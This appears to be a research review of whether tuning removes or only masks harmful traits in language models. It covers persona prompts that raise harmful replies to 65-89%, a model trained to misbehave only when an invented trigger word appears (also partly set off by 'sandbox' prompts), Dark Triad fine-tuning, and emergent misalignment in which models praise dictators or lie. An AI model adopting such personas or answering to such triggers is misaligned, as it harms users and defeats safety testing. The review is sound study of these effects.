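Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default behaviour of three tuned models with the characters they can play. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a jester, and averaged the activations for each role. They call the direction from the average role to the default assistant the assistant axis. It closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ, and the assistant lies near one end.

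When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the traits differed mainly along a scale from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. The tuned models could therefore still represent bitter characters as very different from calm ones, even though their default character was close to the calm end.

This structure seems to predate post-training. When the researchers fed the tuned Gemma 2 model's role-play replies to its base version, the main dimensions of difference were nearly the same in both models. They also used the assistant axis from tuned models to steer the base versions of Gemma and Llama as they completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as". The completions from both models described a kinder and more helpful speaker, and Gemma's used words like "anxious" and "impatient" less often. Post-training may therefore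 have made an existing calm, helpful type of character the default without removing the others.

The base version was processing text that the tuned version had generated, though. This is a good way to compare how two models represent the same text, but it doesn't show whether both could generate it. Finding the same dimensions in both also doesn't show that the distances along them are equal, since a network could keep every direction and still halve the distances between characters.

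Prompts could still move the tuned models far from their default behavior. When a prompt assigned a persona likely to go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. The models also drifted away from the assistant character during long conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to that character.

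To tether them more firmly, the researchers set a lower limit $\tau$ on how assistant-like the activations could be. If $v$ is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min\left(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\right)$$

The rule deliberately restricts the range of activations inside the network by raising any that fall below the limit back up to it. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional understanding. The limit would have made little difference if ordinary tuning had already confined the activations to this range. Many harmful replies remained, so restricting even an important direction doesn't put the behaviour out of reach.

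### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures whether hostility, anxiety or callousness is represented less strongly in a tuned model than in its base version. Soligo and colleagues came closest for preference tuning. They found that DPO weakened Gemma's internal signal for negative emotions, but they compared two versions of an already tuned model.

A proper test would give the base and tuned models the same hostile and friendly texts. Researchers would find the direction separately in each model and check how similar the two directions are. They could then compare the gap between the two kinds of text, relative to the typical size of each model's activations, and how accurately each model's activations distinguish new texts. Finally, they would steer both models with pushes of the same relative size while the models continued the same passages, count the incoherent continuations,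 and repeat the steering with random directions.

Running the test on Olmo 3, whose training stages are published, could separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the stages before and after it. A full steering sweep took Zeng and colleagues about 13 hours per trait on one graphics processor, so testing three traits in the base model and after each of three later stages would take only roughly 160 hours.

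## Traits restored by further training

Further training sometimes brings out behaviour that prompts can't. After one-sided tuning, Dierking and colleagues' models could hardly give the opposing side's answers, but brief training on a related task restored those answers. If a little narrow training makes a tuned model broadly anxious or callous, the model had probably kept most of what it needed to show the trait. But the new training may instead have taught the trait afresh, in which case the result is weak evidence about what preference tuning had left in place.

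### Restoring a trait or teaching it

The answers to 36 two-choice questions carry at most 36 bits of information, far too little to describe how a manipulative person treats colleagues, strangers and rules. If a model trained on them becomes manipulative in all these ways, the rest must have come from the model itself. The breadth of the change is also evidence of this, because a model that had only memorised the examples would change only on similar questions.

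But any model trained on novels has learned what manipulative people are like, and it could use this to learn a disposition it never had. A better test is to give the same training to a model that has lost the trait and to one that never had it, and see whether the first learns it faster.

A simplified calculation shows why a trait is harder to restore when tuning has made it less likely. In the earlier exam example, tuning cut the rate of anxious replies to 0.075%. If each new training example multiplied the odds of an anxious reply by 1.22, 36 examples would raise the rate to about 50%. If tuning had instead cut the probability to $10^{-30}$, each example would have to multiply the odds by nearly seven to reach the same rate in 36 examples.

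Jain, Kirk and colleagues ran this comparison on small models that write children's stories (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). They trained the models on stories that included plot twists, trained them further to avoid twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose original training stories had no twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during the last stage of training.

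| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to avoid twists (six versions) | 12–69% | 44–88% | 50–81% | 75–94% |
| The two versions that started at 12% | 12% | 44% and 56% | 69% and 81% | 75% and 81% |
| Never shown twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Four of the six versions still wrote many twists at the start, so their high rates after 30 steps partly reflect their starting rates. Only the two that started at the same rate as the control can be compared with it fairly. Those two learned faster, but nearly all the percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The prediction errors are better evidence. In the models that had once learned about twists, the error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control models never reached.

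Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability in place. In some of their models that count letters, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original skill. However, their models are tiny by current standards, and they tested abilities such as writing plot twists rather than personality traits.

None of the trait studies below includes a model that never had the trait, and such a model would be hard to make. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining data affected their models' Dark Triad scores, but even their filtered data, which contained little text about AI, could still have included text about human villains.

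### Training on Dark Triad questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on personality questionnaires and compared the models with people. They first gave 318 people the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire with nine statements per trait, scored from 1 to 5. The participants also took tests of empathy, moral judgement, risk-taking and deception, but because of technical problems only 277 had complete results.

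People who reported more pleasure at others' suffering scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism. Machiavellian people were also more willing to accept harm to someone for a greater good. When the researchers tested their equations on held-out participants, the other measures explained about half of the variance in psychopathy and a quarter of the variance in Machiavellianism. The equation for narcissism was less accurate than predicting the average score for everyone, so the human results are a weak standard for judging whether a model behaves like a narcissist.

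The researchers then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the answers that an extreme scorer would give to older questionnaires. The training sets had 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy. OpenAI's models were trained without 20 of the psychopathy statements, which broke the company's usage rules. Half the correct answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the training didn't simply teach the models to agree. The table shows average scores on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training sets.

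| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Training on the opposite answers lowered the scores, to an average of 1.89 across the three traits, so the rise in the table came from the content of the answers and not from training on questionnaires itself. The paper gives 2.73 as the baseline for this average, but that is the Machiavellianism score. The three baseline scores average 2.51, so the drop was probably about 0.6 points, not the 0.8 the printed figures imply.

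The traits were hard to raise separately. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever its target, and training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy more than training on psychopathy did. In the three versions trained on a single trait, the target rose by an average of 1.32 points and the other two traits by 1.16, so most of the effect was common to all three.

One explanation is that these models represent the Dark Triad largely as a single kind of bad character, so training on one trait also brings out the others. That would resemble the human sample, in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism. But the training sets also overlap. The narcissism questionnaire includes "I find it easy to manipulate people", and the psychopathy questionnaire has several statements about flattering and deceiving others. All three sets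 therefore taught some Machiavellianism directly, which may be why it always ranked highest.

Psychopathy rose by more points than any other trait in every version, but it also started lowest and had the most room to rise. As a share of the distance to the top of the scale, Machiavellianism rose more than psychopathy in every version. Even training on psychopathy closed more of that distance for Machiavellianism (54%) than for psychopathy (50%). Lulla and colleagues speculate that safety training suppresses psychopathy most, which would leave it especially sensitive to small interventions, but these scores do not show that it was unusually easy to restore.

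The changes also appeared outside questionnaires, though less convincingly. The models trained on all three sets endorsed a harmful action in 72% of dilemmas where it served a greater good, up from 50% before training, and in 44% of dilemmas where it did not, up from 22%. They also told more lies for their own gain, averaging 1.44 out of a possible three, up from 1.03.

Two of these three rates moved towards 50%, the rate guessing would produce, and the researchers acknowledge that the trained models had become worse at following instructions in general. Guessing can't explain the 72%, but a tendency to endorse whatever action the question described could.

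The training also used a system prompt that described the model as simulating personality profiles for research, so the models may have learned to role-play. The study is good evidence that these tuned models retained detailed information about dark personalities, and that training on a few dozen answers was enough to make them describe themselves that way. It is much weaker evidence that they had a dark disposition all along.

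### A trait tied to an invented word

Researchers can also build a model whose disfavoured traits appear only in one context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* describes a model that scored low on the Dark Triad unless its system prompt contained an invented word. The researchers built it while trying to get models to learn harmless features of their training examples, such as writing in German, without learning the harmful content.

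The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode, named with an invented word. They then gave the model ordinary assistant training and fine-tuned it on examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, always with a system prompt saying it was in that mode. They hoped the model would attribute the bad advice to the mode and behave well everywhere else.

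This partly worked. Without the word, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had never read the documents. With the word, the two models were about equally misaligned. The researchers conclude that their method leaves the behaviour in place and makes it depend on the word.

Besides changing the model's advice, the word raised its TRAIT scores for neuroticism, extraversion and the Dark Triad, and lowered those for agreeableness and conscientiousness. The direction of each shift was the same in all five versions of the model, which differed in writing style. The advice examples were not meant to teach neuroticism, so the model seems to have linked the mode to a whole character.

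This model scores very low without the cue and very high with it because its designers trained it to depend on the cue. They chose the cue, explained its meaning in hundreds of millions of words of text, and used it throughout the harmful training. Ordinary tuning has no such step, and it might create only much weaker cues by accident, or none.

Even this deliberately built boundary did not fully contain the behaviour. Describing the model as in a "quarantine", "simulation" or "sandbox" mode, without the invented word, raised the rate of harmful advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%. Before the harmful training, the same descriptions produced no harmful advice. A tester who didn't know the word could therefore have found some of the behaviour with related prompts.

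### Traits as adjustable weight updates

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. If researchers store the change separately, they can add it back at any strength:

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W$$

$W$ is the original set of weights, $\Delta W$ is the change from training, and $s$ is a number the researchers choose. Setting $s$ to 0.5 applies half the change, and a negative $s$ reverses it. *Personality Vector* (2025) introduced a method of this kind for adjusting and combining all the Big Five traits.

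*Persona Cartography* (2026) reports a broader test on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using small trained updates that each raise or lower one trait. Increasing an update's strength $s$ mostly kept moving the trait in the intended direction, and combining two updates had roughly the sum of their separate effects. At moderate strengths, the models did about as well as before on tests of general ability.

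The updates also changed behaviour. Moving a model along the neuroticism axis changed how much frustration it expressed, and moving it along the agreeableness axis changed how sycophantic it was. When the researchers repeated Soligo and colleagues' impossible puzzles with Gemma, reversing the update that raised neuroticism reduced expressed frustration about as much as an update trained to lower neuroticism.

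Subtracting the update for anxiety makes the model calmer, which supports the view that training restores a trait the model already had. If the update had only memorised anxious replies, subtracting it would not be expected to produce calm ones. The result suggests that training moved the model along a dimension it already used to distinguish calm from anxious behaviour. However, a control update trained to leave all five traits alone still altered some behaviour, and made one model apologise needlessly almost as often as the update for agreeableness did. Some of any change therefore comes from the training procedure rather than the trait.

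If a model already has what a trait needs, it should be possible to produce the trait without training. On a personality benchmark, Feng and colleagues found that steering with directions from the model's own activations scored an average of 9.60, while fine-tuning scored 9.61. These averages suggest that fine-tuning added almost nothing the model lacked, but they combine many traits and could hide exceptions such as self-interest, which steering barely raised in the same study.

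### Emergent misalignment

Training can make a model broadly hostile even when the examples never mention hostility. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

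That control suggests the model responds to what the examples imply about their author. Someone who quietly hands over unsafe code is probably careless or malicious, and a model that learns to write like that person may adopt the rest of their character. Also in 2025, Wang and colleagues found features inside a model that correspond to a "misaligned persona". According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the activity of these features predicts emergent misalignment, and changing it changes the behaviour.

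There are competing explanations for the broad change. It could be a by-product of training, if the adjustments that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* also describes a 2026 proposal based on superposition, the tendency of networks to store many features in overlapping directions, so that strengthening one can strengthen its neighbours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question contested and points out that the misalignment varies. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations.

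Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the narrow training, using a tuned Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical replies twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the speaker was described as cautious, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences for code, medicine, finance and sport lay in similar directions, with an overlap more than 600 times what chance would produce.

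Nadaf then blocked these directions while training the model on bad advice, and separately added them to the original model without training it.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with random directions blocked | 27.5% |
| The same, with the persona directions blocked | 0.0% |
| No training, persona directions added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

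The last row is strong evidence that further training restored the trait rather than taught it, since the tuned model became broadly misaligned without learning anything new. Zeng and colleagues' transferred "evil" direction had a similar effect, but it came from a fine-tuned relative and these directions came from the model itself. The blocking result is harder to interpret, because blocking also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. It may have left the model unable to portray any reckless character.

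Nadaf's results count against the idea that the model infers an author's intentions. The same model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure version of the code and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original finding. The experiments also cover only one model and don't show whether pretraining or post-training created the persona directions.

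Other research supports the idea of a shared structure. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar directions in separately trained misaligned models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The model's state before the training therefore helps determine which bad behaviour appears.

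Nadaf also tried to remove the misalignment from models that already had it. In one attempt, Nadaf edited the weights to remove the persona directions, then measured how strong a push along those directions was needed to bring the behaviour back. The edited model needed no stronger a push than the unedited one, and about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the part of the network that the edit was meant to clear.
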